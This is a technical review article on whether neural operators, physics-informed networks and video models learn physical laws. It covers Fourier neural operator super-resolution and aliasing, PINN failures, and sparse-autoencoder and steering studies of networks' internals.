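A differential equation holds at every point in space, but a network learns from values on a grid. If a network has learned the equation, rather than a pattern specific to its training grid, its predictions should stay consistent when the grid changes. In 2020, Zongyi Li and co-authors introduced the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which they designed with this in mind, and reported that an FNO trained on a coarse grid could predict accurately on a finer one. Others have since found that it often can't, and researchers disagree about whether the design or the way people use it causes the failures.

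### Solution operators

An operator turns one function into another. The solution operator of the heat equation, for example, turns a temperature profile into the profile a fixed time later. On a ring it has a simple form. A wave that fits k times around the ring keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor

e^(−νk²t)

where t is the elapsed time and ν measures how well the ring conducts heat. If νt = 0.1, the factors for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.905, 0.670 and 0.407, so the profile cos x + cos 3x becomes 0.905 cos x + 0.407 cos 3x.

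Farazpay and Bora (2026) point out in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* that one time step of any such linear equation multiplies each wave by a factor that depends only on the wave's frequency. In a nonlinear equation, waves combine to make new waves, so no list of factors can reproduce a time step.

### Inside a Fourier layer

An FNO starts by turning the input value at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels. It then passes these through several Fourier layers, each of which computes

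new v(x) = σ(W v(x) + F⁻¹[R F(v)](x))

The calculation has five steps:

1. The Fourier transform F rewrites each channel as a sum of waves.
2. For each frequency k up to a cutoff, the layer multiplies the waves by a learned matrix R(k), which also mixes the channels. It drops all higher frequencies.
3. The inverse transform F⁻¹ turns the result back into values in space.
4. The layer adds a pointwise term, W v(x), which multiplies the original values by a learned matrix W that is the same at every point.
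5. A nonlinear function σ, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values with 0), acts on each point separately.

After the last layer, a small network turns the channels at each point into the output.

Suppose a layer has one channel, a cutoff of 2 and no nonlinearity. It multiplies frequencies 1 and 2 by W + R(k) and all higher frequencies by W alone. With W = 0.407, R(1) = 0.498 and R(2) = 0.263, the layer matches the ring's factors for frequencies 1 to 3, but it also multiplies frequency 4 by 0.407, when the true factor is 0.202. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, justify the cutoff by arguing that low frequencies contain most of the structure in many physical systems.

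The weights belong to frequencies, not grid points, so the same FNO can run on 8 points or 800.

### Running on any grid is not the same as being right on it

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, separate two properties that researchers sometimes conflate. An operator has discretization invariance if its output approaches the output for the complete input function as the input grid becomes finer. Averaging temperatures across the grid has this property, but summing them doesn't, because doubling the number of points roughly doubles the sum. Discretization invariance doesn't require the output to be correct, so even an FNO with random weights can have it.

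Zero-shot super-resolution is the ability to predict accurately on a fine grid after training only on coarse outputs. The network must predict correct values at points where it never had a training target.

Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022), in *Spectral Neural Operators*, argue that the usual test of this ability can be too easy, because more points don't always add detail. If a profile on a ring contains only frequencies up to 10, 21 points determine it completely, and sampling it at 100 points adds no information. They propose testing networks on frequencies that were absent from training.

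In one such test, they trained an FNO to integrate functions made of frequencies 15 to 25. Its relative error was 0.12 on that range, 0.61 on frequencies 10 to 20, and 1.0 on frequencies 5 to 15, where the error was as large as the answer. Simple numerical integration rules handle all three ranges. Integrating a wave divides its amplitude by its frequency, so one rule covers every frequency. An FNO has a separate matrix for each frequency, and learning the right matrix for frequency 15 does little to help it learn the one for frequency 10.

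### How a grid creates false waves

A ring of 8 equally spaced points can represent frequencies up to 4. Suppose a network squares a wave of frequency 3 at each point. The exact result is

cos²(3x) = ½ + ½ cos 6x

which contains frequency 6. At the 8 grid points, cos 6x has exactly the same values as cos 2x, so the Fourier transform reports a wave of frequency 2. The two curves differ only between the grid points:

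| Position x | True value, ½ + ½ cos 6x | Reconstruction from 8 points, ½ + ½ cos 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| π/8 (between grid points) | 0.146 | 0.854 |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3π/8 (between grid points) | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| π/2 | 0 | 0 |

This is aliasing, which also made image classifiers less equivariant. It affects an FNO because the next layer multiplies the false wave by R(2). If R(2) is 0.8 and the cutoff is 3, the spectral part of that layer outputs a constant plus 0.4 cos 2x. On 16 points, the transform gives the correct frequency, 6, which the layer drops, leaving only the constant. The same weights and input therefore give different outputs on the two grids.

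In *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators*, Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from functions to operators. A computer samples the input, calculates with the samples and reconstructs an output function from the result. Operator aliasing is the difference between the operator's true output and this reconstruction. For the squared wave on 8 points, it is ½ cos 6x − ½ cos 2x. It disappears if the output grid has twice as many points as the input grid, because squaring at most doubles the highest frequency. Bartolucci and colleagues call a network "representation equivalent" if it has no operator aliasing on any grid that can represent its inputs and outputs. Its calculations on all such grids then describe the same operator, though not necessarily the one that solves the equation.

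Aliasing can be large in practice. Fanaskov and Oseledets calculated that when a ReLU acts on the highest frequency a grid can represent, the part of the result that the grid can't represent is 31 per cent of the size of the whole. They also trained an FNO to differentiate functions and ran it on a grid twice as fine. Its outputs on the two grids differed by about 25 per cent on average. They argue that an FNO trained on a coarse grid learns weights that compensate for the aliasing there, and that this compensation causes errors when a finer grid removes the aliasing. In their tests, moving to finer grids roughly doubled the error for integration and raised it fivefold for differentiation.

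### Changing the grid and the frequencies separately

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested FNOs on Darcy flow (the seepage of fluid through a porous material), Burgers' equation (a simple model of steepening waves) and turbulent flow. For Darcy flow, they first removed all frequencies above 8, so that grids from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 contained the same information. Networks trained on one grid still produced false detail above frequency 8. The researchers then kept the grid at 128 × 128 and varied the highest frequency in the data. The networks predicted unfamiliar frequencies badly and added high-frequency detail to test cases that had none.

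Ordinary super-resolution changes the grid and the frequencies together. The table gives the mean squared error for unfiltered Darcy flow in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs:

| Training grid | Tested at 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

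Each network was most accurate on the grid it was trained on. When the network trained at 16 × 16 was tested at 128 × 128, its error was more than five times its usual level. The network trained at 128 × 128 lost little accuracy at 64 × 64.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried a design that avoids aliasing by always working at one internal resolution. It reproduced the frequencies in its training data well but could not predict any higher ones. They propose training on several resolutions at once instead. Training on two resolutions improved accuracy on those two, but not consistently on the others. Training on all four resolutions improved accuracy on all four, even when 70 per cent of the examples came from the coarsest grid. For turbulent flow, training on a mostly coarse mixture took 9.6 hours, compared with 21.9 hours on the finest grid alone.

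Multi-resolution training is useful to engineers, but it removes the need to extrapolate to a new grid. The mixed results with two resolutions suggest that it helps mainly because the training data cover more grids, rather than because the network learns a rule that holds across grids.

### A dispute about software and settings

Duruisseaux and colleagues reject the conclusion that FNOs can't do zero-shot super-resolution. One of them, Anandkumar, co-invented the FNO, and their guide accompanies the software library that Sakarvadia and colleagues used. Duruisseaux and colleagues attribute the stripes in the published Darcy predictions to a software fault. The Fourier coefficients of a real-valued field must obey a symmetry, which the inverse transform handled incorrectly on some graphics processors.

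Duruisseaux and colleagues also criticise two settings. The networks retained slightly too many frequencies for a 16 × 16 grid, which leaves no room for the waves that nonlinearities create. They lacked padding, an extra margin that keeps the Fourier transform from treating opposite edges of the domain as neighbours. With the fault corrected and both settings changed, an FNO trained at 16 × 16 produced predictions without stripes at 128 × 128.

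The stripes are therefore poor evidence against FNOs, but the fault doesn't explain all the errors. Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the test on an ordinary processor, an Apple chip and four models of Nvidia graphics processor. The size of the errors varied widely between machines, but on all of them the predictions departed from the true spectrum above frequency 8, the highest frequency that the training grid could represent. Duruisseaux and colleagues acknowledge that high-frequency errors remain after their corrections. The remaining dispute is mostly about how accurate a fine-grid prediction has to be to count as a success.

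### When super-resolution is impossible

Some failures have nothing to do with software or settings. Subedi and Tewari consider operators of the form

output at y = s(y) × ∫₀¹ x v(x) dx

where v is the input function and s(y) is either 1 or −1 at each grid point, without any pattern. On the training grid this is trivial to learn, because a single example reveals the sign at every point. But it gives no information about the signs in between. Suppose that all input values lie between a and 1, and that the test grid has m times as many points as the training grid. Then for any learning method, there is an operator of this kind for which the expected squared error on the test grid is at least

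(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

however many examples the method receives.

For instance, if the input is 0.8 everywhere, the integral is 0.4 and every output is 0.4 or −0.4. If the test grid has twice as many points, half of them are new. The best guess at a new point is 0, which has a squared error of 0.16, so the average squared error over the whole grid is 0.08. The formula gives the same value for a = 0.8 and m = 2. With four times as many points, the average error rises to 0.12.

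The proof chooses the signs by tossing coins. At a new point the right answer is then c or −c with equal probability, where c is the integral. Any prediction p has the average squared error

½(p − c)² + ½(p + c)² = p² + c²

which is never less than c². The integral is at least a/2, and a fraction 1 − 1/m of the test points are new, which gives the bound. If the average over all sign patterns is this large, at least one pattern must be this bad. The theorem's wording is slightly stronger than its proof, because it describes one operator that defeats every method. A method that happened to output that operator would succeed, so the difficult operator has to depend on the method.

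Subedi and Tewari trained an FNO on such an operator with 128 grid points. Its relative error was 0.0066 on that grid, 0.96 on 256 points and 1.23 on 512. A network that was perfect on the old points and output 0 at every new one would have had errors of 0.71 and 0.87 on the two finer grids, so the FNO's values at the new points were less accurate than zeros.

### Smoothness makes it possible again

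Physical fields rarely change sign at random from point to point. Subedi and Tewari show that super-resolution becomes possible if the outputs are Hölder continuous, meaning that values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most c r^α, for fixed numbers c and α. Both the true outputs and the network's outputs have to satisfy this. On evenly spaced grids, the expected squared errors then obey

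error on test grid ≤ 2 × error on training grid + 8c²d^α/N^(2α)

where N is the number of training points in each direction and d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, with c and α equal to 1 and N = 128, the last term is about 0.0005. Doubling N cuts it to a quarter, and it doesn't grow however fine the test grid becomes.

The proof compares each new point with the nearest training point and does not use a differential equation. A network can therefore do well at super-resolution simply because its outputs and the true outputs are both smooth.

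Without viscosity, Burgers' equation produces shocks, where the solution jumps and the smoothness condition fails. An FNO trained on a 128-point grid had a relative error of 5.8 per cent on that grid, 16.1 per cent on 256 points and 20.5 per cent on 512. The errors were largest near the shocks.

For Darcy flow, the impossibility theorem doesn't explain the errors that Sakarvadia and colleagues found, because the solutions are Hölder continuous inside the domain as long as the material's permeability stays within fixed positive limits. The behavior of the network's outputs may partly explain these errors. The outputs are also Hölder continuous, but their constant c grows with the weights on high frequencies, so an FNO can match the data at every grid point and still oscillate strongly in between.

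*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (Yen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where coarse outputs contain enough information in principle. One task in the study, which covered about 46,000 trained networks, was to compute ½ du/dx + 2u² for polynomials u of degree 5 or less. The answer is a polynomial of degree 10 or less, so 11 exact values determine it. The networks always received the input at 150 points, but the number of output points in training varied from 10 to 150.

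Other designs improved little beyond about 75 output points, but FNOs kept improving. FNOs also did much better when the training and test grids matched. On coarse grids, they fitted the training points approximately but missed the curve between them. Part of the difficulty is that a Fourier series treats the two ends of the interval as neighbours, which suits periodic functions better than polynomials.

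### Constant accuracy on finer grids, errors around obstacles

In September 2026 Farazpay and Bora reported that they had trained one-dimensional FNOs on 128 points and tested them on 256 and 512 points without retraining. Over five training runs, the rollout error fell by 1.2 to 2.9 per cent on the finer grids.

This doesn't contradict the failures elsewhere. The networks retained 16 frequencies, whereas a 128-point grid can represent 64, so the grid could also represent many of the higher-frequency waves that nonlinearities create. The simulations also started from smooth fields, so the finer grids probably contained little that was missing from the training grid. Subedi and Tewari's bound and the advice of Duruisseaux and colleagues both suggest that an FNO will do well under these conditions.

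Another test in the same study kept the grid fixed but changed the physical situation. The networks had to predict how a substance would drift and spread through a two-dimensional region around new arrangements of three rectangular obstacles. The FNO's error was 0.0101. A convolutional network, which combines only nearby points in each layer, had an error of 0.0067 and did better in all five training runs. An obstacle directly affects only the substance next to it, which suits a local design, while a Fourier layer links every point to every other. The gap narrowed and could reverse in a harder version of the task, so the result isn't a general ranking of the two designs. It does show that keeping accuracy on finer grids doesn't guarantee accuracy in new surroundings, even when the same equation holds.

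### Do the spectral weights match the Green's function?

For a linear equation, the solution at a point y is a weighted sum of the input f at all points x:

u(y) = ∫ g(y, x) f(x) dx

The weighting g, called the Green's function, gives the response at y to a concentrated source at x. On a uniform ring, it depends only on the distance and direction from x to y. Its Fourier coefficients are then, up to a constant, the factors for each frequency, such as 0.905, 0.670 and 0.407 in the heat example. The matrices R(k) in a Fourier layer are also the Fourier coefficients of a kernel, which raises the question of whether training turns them into the equation's coefficients.

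The weights can't be compared directly with the Green's function, though. In the one-channel example, the wave of frequency 1 is multiplied by W + R(1), so W = 0.407 and R(1) = 0.498 have the same effect on that wave as W = 0 and R(1) = 0.905. With several layers and channels, many more combinations of weights produce the same predictions. Near a wall, the true Green's function also depends on where the source is, but the kernel in a Fourier layer is the same everywhere, so other parts of the network have to account for the difference.

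A more informative test would be to feed single waves into the whole trained network and measure how much each one shrinks. If the network had learned the heat equation for νt = 0.1, the logarithms of the shrinkage factors at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 would be −0.1, −0.4 and −0.9, proportional to the square of the frequency.

*Analysis of Fourier Neural Operators via Effective Field Theory* (Kim, 2025) treats the weights before training as random numbers and uses methods from statistical physics to calculate how signals change from layer to layer. Nonlinearities inevitably pass some of the signal to frequencies above the cutoff. With smooth nonlinearities, the more complex interactions between waves weaken as the network gets wider. With the ReLU, the signal spreads over a broad range of frequencies and fades only slowly. This transfer to higher frequencies causes aliasing, but it also lets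 an FNO produce detail that its Fourier layers would otherwise discard.

Kim also derives how large the initial weights should be so that small differences between inputs neither explode nor vanish as they pass through the layers. Starting from weights of this size made training on Burgers' equation faster and more stable. But the calculation describes random weights, so it can't show whether training produces anything like a Green's function.

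Farazpay and Bora provide some indirect evidence about trained networks. They trained some FNOs with a penalty for violating the known equation and compared them with FNOs that had the best of several general-purpose adjustments. In the largest networks, the penalty reduced the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 for three nonlinear equations. For the heat equation, which is linear, the benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from none, and for another linear equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, the penalty increased the error. Farazpay and Bora interpret this as a sign that a large enough network can learn a linear equation's factors from data alone. That is plausible, at least for the frequencies in the training data, but they compared the networks' errors, not their weights.

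### Grid independence and the equation

A network can learn a solution operator perfectly without learning the equation. On the ring, it could store the right factor for every frequency and work on every grid, but only for νt = 0.1. For half that time, the factors are 0.951, 0.819 and 0.638. The heat equation gives these factors and those for any other time or material, but the network can't calculate them unless its training varied time and material.

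Failure on a new grid is also ambiguous, because the best rule for one grid can be wrong on another. In a nonlinear system, waves too short for a coarse grid to represent still influence the ones it can represent, so the best rule for the coarse values differs from the original equation. Farazpay and Bora measured this difference by checking how well the true solutions, sampled on ever coarser grids, satisfied the original equation. The mismatch grew from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ for two nonlinear equations but remained negligible for the heat equation. A network trained on turbulence data from a coarse grid should therefore learn a correction for the missing waves, and that correction would be wrong on a finer grid. Aliasing is different because it comes from the network's own calculations rather than the physics.

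Fanaskov and Oseledets's test of unfamiliar frequencies tests more directly whether a network has learned the equation, because an equation relates different frequencies. Someone who knows that temperature waves fade at a rate proportional to k² can use frequencies 1 to 10 to predict frequency 11, on any grid fine enough to represent it. A standard Fourier layer does not tie R(11) to R(10).

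## What do the insides of physics-informed networks and fluid-dynamics models show?

Most of the networks discussed so far had to infer the law from data. In a physics-informed network, or PINN, researchers put the differential equation into the training loss. The network can still satisfy the equation without representing its terms. Researchers have looked for those terms inside PINNs, and for physical concepts inside large fluid models such as Walrus.

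### The loss of a physics-informed network

A PINN takes a position x and a time t and outputs u(x, t), the value of one particular solution. For Burgers' equation, the residual is

R = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x²

which is zero wherever u satisfies the equation. Training minimises

loss = average R² + average error at the start² + average error at the boundaries²

Software calculates the derivatives in R exactly by differentiating the network. The loss needs no solution data beyond the initial and boundary conditions.

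The network only has to return u, and the training program calculates R from that output. A very fine, smoothly interpolated table of the correct solution would also have a residual near zero, although it would contain neither u ∂u/∂x nor ν ∂²u/∂x².

A PINN of this kind also covers only one solution over a fixed period. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026), Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues trained one on Burgers' equation for times 0 to 1. Between times 1 and 2, its error rose from 3.9 to 31.8 per cent, and its mean squared residual grew about 1,700-fold. Anyone who knew the equation could have used a solver to continue the solution past time 1.

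The team also enlarged the weights of one layer at a time to find which layer most affected each of seven quantities, including velocity, its derivatives and viscosity. For times 0.5 to 0.8, well inside the training range, the most influential layer was the same as over the full range for only two of the seven. But this is weak evidence of disorder, because for most quantities the top layer came first in only about a third of the 100 trials, and the team tested a single network. Enlarging the layer that most affected viscosity usually changed the flow in the wrong direction, which isn't surprising because the network was trained on only one viscosity.

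### A low loss with the wrong solution

The convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, moves a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies the equation, and only the starting state rules it out. When β is large, PINNs often match the starting wave but output zero almost everywhere else.

Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Spectral bias:** networks learn short waves slowly, which leaves sharp features unresolved.
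- **Imbalance:** one part of the loss outweighs the others. According to *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), the residual often dominates early training and suppresses the starting and boundary conditions.
- **Propagation:** information from the starting state doesn't spread to later times.
- **Precision:** 32-bit arithmetic is too coarse for the optimiser to make progress.
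- **Overfitting:** the network makes R small at the training points but not between them.

*A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) names spectral bias and imbalance as the main obstacles. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, make a good case that overfitting explains failures on the convection and wave equations. In their failed networks, the residual dipped at the training points but was large around them, and the loss on other points stayed high. For the wave equation, 64-bit training worked on a grid of 10,201 points but failed on one of 144. Adding a penalty on steep changes in the residual made training succeed on the smaller grid too.

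For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes sharp boundaries between two phases, the training and test losses by contrast both stayed high. Using 64-bit arithmetic was enough to fix the problem, so this failure came from the optimisation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the quantities that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions in activation space, called features, without labels. It turns a list of activations h into strengths zₖ, which are never negative, and rebuilds h as a sum of the directions dₖ, each of length 1:

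loss = |h − Σ zₖdₖ|² + λ Σ zₖ

The formula omits a constant offset. Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and its second rewards using few features and keeping their strengths low. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild h with strengths 3 and 4, totalling 7. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 5, so training favours it. Researchers hope that a direction that often suffices on its own corresponds to something a person would recognise.

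### Are the equation's terms inside?

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, applied sparse autoencoders and linear probes to 36 PINNs, three for each of 12 problems. They compared the activations with physical fields calculated from separate reference solutions. Fields calculated from a network's own output would partly match its last layer even if that output was wrong.

Each result also had to exceed the 95th percentile of scores from null networks, which were untrained networks and PINNs trained on other problems. This control mattered most for smooth solutions. For the heat equation, probes recovered the solution and its derivatives almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. Across the first six problems, the best single feature beat the null networks for 13 of 25 fields, and a probe on the whole layer did so for 16.

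The team then registered five predictions before training networks on three further problems. They predicted that the equation's terms would be readable from the last hidden layer, that they would become more readable with depth, and that single features would follow them. They also expected the size of the solution's first and second derivatives to beat the null networks, and the size of the solution itself not to. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 individual checks passing. The R² values for the terms were:

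| Problem | Term | Trained PINN | Null networks, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting state | u ∂u/∂x | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| | ν ∂²u/∂x² | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | u² ∂u/∂x | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| | ν ∂²u/∂x² | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Drift and diffusion | a ∂u/∂x | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| | D ∂²u/∂x² | 0.998 | 0.224 |

The results for the diffusion terms, which contain second derivatives, are the most convincing because a polynomial in position, time and the network's own output predicted these terms less well (R² of 0.36 to 0.70) than the others (0.81 to 0.96).

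It is less clear that the activations encode these terms because the equation was in the loss. The null networks for the first problem included three PINNs trained on the same Burgers equation from a different starting state, and at least one of them must have scored no higher than 0.149 on the diffusion term. The activations therefore seem to encode the term's values along one solution, not a general way to calculate it. A network fitted to the solution's values, with no equation in its loss, might encode the same thing, since it would have to reproduce the same sharp curves. Comparing a PINN with such a network would show what the equation contributes.

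### Removing features from a PINN

To test whether the features matter to the output, Patil and colleagues subtracted one feature's rescaled contribution, zₖdₖ, from the activations and ran the remaining layers. On average, 48 to 49 per cent of the change in the solution fell in the fifth of the domain where the matching physical field was strongest. When they removed other features that changed the output by the same overall amount, only 21 to 26 per cent fell there. This is weak evidence in the last hidden layer, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer and so changes exactly where the feature is active. But the result also held in the two preceding layers.

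The effect on the residual was inconsistent. In the second-to-last hidden layer, removing matched features raised the squared residual about twice as much as removing the comparison features for the heat equation, and 3.5 times as much for the nonlinear Schrödinger equation. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, removing the comparison features raised it more. When the team removed a feature aligned with one term of an equation, that term changed most in only about half of cases, no more often than with the comparison features. The matched features affect the solution in the expected places, but there is no good evidence that the network uses them as terms of an equation.

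Individual directions also depended on the autoencoder's random starting point. Matched directions from two training runs were hardly more alike than random ones, although the maps of where features were active agreed well. The autoencoder wasn't very sparse either, with about 170 features active at a typical point, more than the 128 units in the layer.

### What failed PINNs contain

The PINNs failed almost completely on the Allen–Cahn equation and on convection at speed 30. In the Allen–Cahn networks, a probe did no better than it did in the null networks on any of the five fields. In the convection networks, one feature had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the quantity that determines the solution, but the correlation was −0.04 after the team removed the effect of time. Because x only ranges from −1 to 1, x − 30t is nearly the same as −30t.

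Patil and colleagues suggest using the method to diagnose what a PINN has learned. However, the method needs a reference solution, which could be used to measure the network's error directly. Training drew 3,000 new random points at every step, so the failures are also evidence that overfitting isn't the only cause of collapse on convection.

### Steering Walrus

Walrus, which has 1.3 billion parameters and 40 transformer blocks, learned from simulations alone, with no equation in its loss. *Physics Steering* obtained a direction for vortices by running Walrus on shear flows, in which layers of fluid slide past one another. The researchers averaged the activations in the last block over flows with vortices, did the same for smooth flows, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the activations a during new predictions:

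new a = a + α |a| Δ/|Δ|

and rescaled the result to its original length. For example, if a is (3, 4), Δ points along (1, 0) and α is 0.2, the sum is (4, 4), which rescales to about (3.5, 3.5).

Subtracting the vortex direction smoothed out existing vortices. However, the subtraction could simply have suppressed all change, which would leave the smooth starting flow in place because Walrus predicts the change at each step. Adding the direction to a smooth flow is a better test, and it produced well-formed vortices at α between 0.4 and 0.5. A direction for diffusion blurred or sharpened the boundaries between fluids. A direction derived from simulations sampled at different frame rates made a vortex form earlier or later.

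The researchers averaged the directions over space to remove the layout of the original flow, so that they could use them on other systems. The vortex direction strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below and added swirls to a compressible gas, mostly along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. The speed direction made the shocks move faster. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid velocity, the vortex direction turned drifting spots into spirals.

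The researchers judged these results by eye, and some were irregular. When they kept the spatial layout, adding and subtracting the vortex direction both increased convection. Smooth flows far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that pressure and velocity became unphysical. One test of the physics would be to steer for a few steps, stop, and compare the rest of the rollout with a conventional solver's output from the state where steering stopped.

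### Sparse features in Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, found much less order in the same model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle block of Walrus, again using shear flows, and looked for features whose total activity rose and fell with the flow's enstrophy (its total squared swirl).

The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. Shuffling the enstrophy values in time gave a chance threshold of 0.30. About 10 per cent of the features exceeded it according to the text, or 6 per cent according to a figure caption. Both percentages are probably too high, because shuffling makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. Enstrophy and many other quantities in a flow change gradually, and any two gradual trends tend to correlate, but shuffling destroys the gradual change. Patil and colleagues rejected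 shuffling as a control for much the same reason.

The features' roles also shifted. Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the top ten features were active in similar places, such as the channels between sliding layers. Later they were no longer active in similar places, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next.

Walrus's predictions also had a systematic error. For the reference flow, a single predicted step looked almost perfect but had too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much at smaller scales. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not establish how this error relates to the features.

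### Why both results can be right

The two studies examined different blocks, and Walrus may organise its activations more simply near the output. Also, a steering direction is an average over many flows and times, whereas an autoencoder splits each set of activations into many parts. Suppose three features contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the vortex direction at one moment, and 0, 1 and 2 later. The features' roles would look unstable, even though the total is 3 both times. Calculating the vortex direction in the middle block and tracking which features contribute to it over time would test this explanation. Steering shows only that pushing the activations in a particular direction creates vortices, not that Walrus normally forms vortices that way.

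Even a perfectly stable vortex feature would not be a law, because it would describe a pattern in the flow but not how that pattern changes, which the Navier–Stokes equations determine.

### Shifting the timing of a wake

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), Hu, Glatt and Liu used features to change the timing of a predicted flow. Their graph network predicts the regular train of vortices behind a cylinder. Such predictions can keep the right pattern while slowly falling out of step with the real flow.

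The team looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like cos θ and sin θ. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ turns cos θ into

cos φ cos θ − sin φ sin θ = cos(θ + φ)

which shifts the oscillation in time without changing its size. The target was the model's own prediction moved by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of sparse features reduced the squared error by 26.1 per cent. The same procedure achieved 16.0 per cent with principal components, a standard way of re-expressing data, and 4.1 per cent with the raw activations.

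Fixed edits did not reduce the error. Adding a constant to the features had no effect, rescaling them more than doubled the squared error, and holding them constant made it almost six times as large. This suggests that the model represents the oscillation through the changing relation between features. But the test covered only one trajectory, the same one Hu and colleagues used to choose the settings, and the remaining error was 99 per cent as large as the target signal.

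### Testing an equation's basic terms

Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, tested whether models can handle part of an equation separately, without examining the models' internals. They tested published models, including some pretrained on many kinds of physics, on a simplified Navier–Stokes equation without pressure or viscosity, which left only external forces and the fluid's transport of its own motion. The models' relative errors were 0.008 to 0.056 on the full equation but 0.133 to 0.308 on the simplified one, which none had seen in training. Models that did better on one also did better on the other, with a correlation of 0.96.

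Ma and colleagues conclude that the models fail to capture the basic components reliably. The test doesn't quite show that, because even a model that had learned the full equation perfectly would fail it. Its predictions would include the effects of pressure and viscosity, which the simplified simulation lacks. A fairer test would use a flow in which some terms of the full equation are naturally zero. For example, in a straight flow whose speed varies only from side to side, the transport and pressure terms are zero, and only viscosity changes the motion. A model that had learned the equation should predict this flow correctly.

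Training on the simplified equation helped. In two dimensions, 24 simplified simulations take about as much compute as one full simulation. Using half of the available simulation compute for simplified simulations reduced a neural operator's error on the full equation from 0.049 to 0.018, and from 0.083 to 0.022 at a higher viscosity. The reduction was much smaller for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, from 0.0037 to 0.0034.

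### When an ability emerges

All these studies examine finished networks. Hitchcock and colleagues instead followed a transformer during training, as it learned to simulate particles that fall and collide in a box. They used susceptibilities, which measure how a network would respond to a small change in its data. To calculate one, they give each state x the weight

e^(hψ(x))

where ψ is a physical quantity, here the total force of all collisions. When h is 0, nothing changes. When h is 0.1, a state with ψ = 10 counts 2.7 times as much as one without collisions. The researchers then sample weights close to the network's current ones, favouring those that fit the reweighted data. The susceptibility is proportional to how fast the average loss changes with h.

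The researchers varied only the weights of the attention heads, which carry information between particles. Early in training, the susceptibility was positive, so emphasising collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative just as the error on colliding particles fell sharply. When they varied all the network's weights, the susceptibility stayed flat.

The error on colliding particles already shows when the network learns to handle collisions. The susceptibility adds evidence that the attention heads are involved, but it doesn't show what rule they use. In these simulations, colliding particles push each other apart with a force proportional to their overlap, plus damping, and a network might approximate this force only for the overlaps common in training.

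Susceptibilities gave a more useful prediction in a second experiment, in which a transformer generated grids of filled and empty cells with an unbroken path of filled cells from bottom to top. They indicated that sparsely filled grids would help the network most in learning to form such paths. The network learned to form paths faster when the researchers retrained it with more of these grids, and more slowly when they retrained it with more densely filled grids.

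## Are video models surprised by physically impossible events?

Infants can't describe what they expect, so developmental psychologists show them two similar scenes, one with an impossible event, and measure how long the infants look at each. Researchers now run a similar test on networks trained on video. They also measure whether generated videos obey physical laws. Some networks detect simple impossible events very well, but even the best video generators often get quantitative laws wrong.

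### Surprise as prediction error

Psychologists test infants with a method called violation of expectation. Renée Baillargeon and co-authors used it in 1985 to test whether five-month-olds have object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist. If infants look longer when a ball that rolled behind a screen has vanished, psychologists infer that the infants expected it to be there.

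For a network, the counterpart of looking time is prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give a network a few frames, let it predict the next ones and calculate

surprise = |prediction − what the video shows|

They repeat this along the whole video and take the average or the maximum. The errors in this table are invented to show how the comparison works:

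| Clip | Ball rolls | Ball is hidden | Screen drops | Afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: the ball is there | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.515 |
| Impossible: the ball is gone | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.540 |
| Possible: a busy street | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.620 |

The network passes on the first two clips because its average error is higher for the impossible one. The street clip has the highest error simply because it is hard to predict, so researchers compare clips that match in everything except the impossible event. The differences in error in real tests are even smaller than in this invented example. In one of Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence, the average difference was about 0.008, while the errors themselves were about 0.57.

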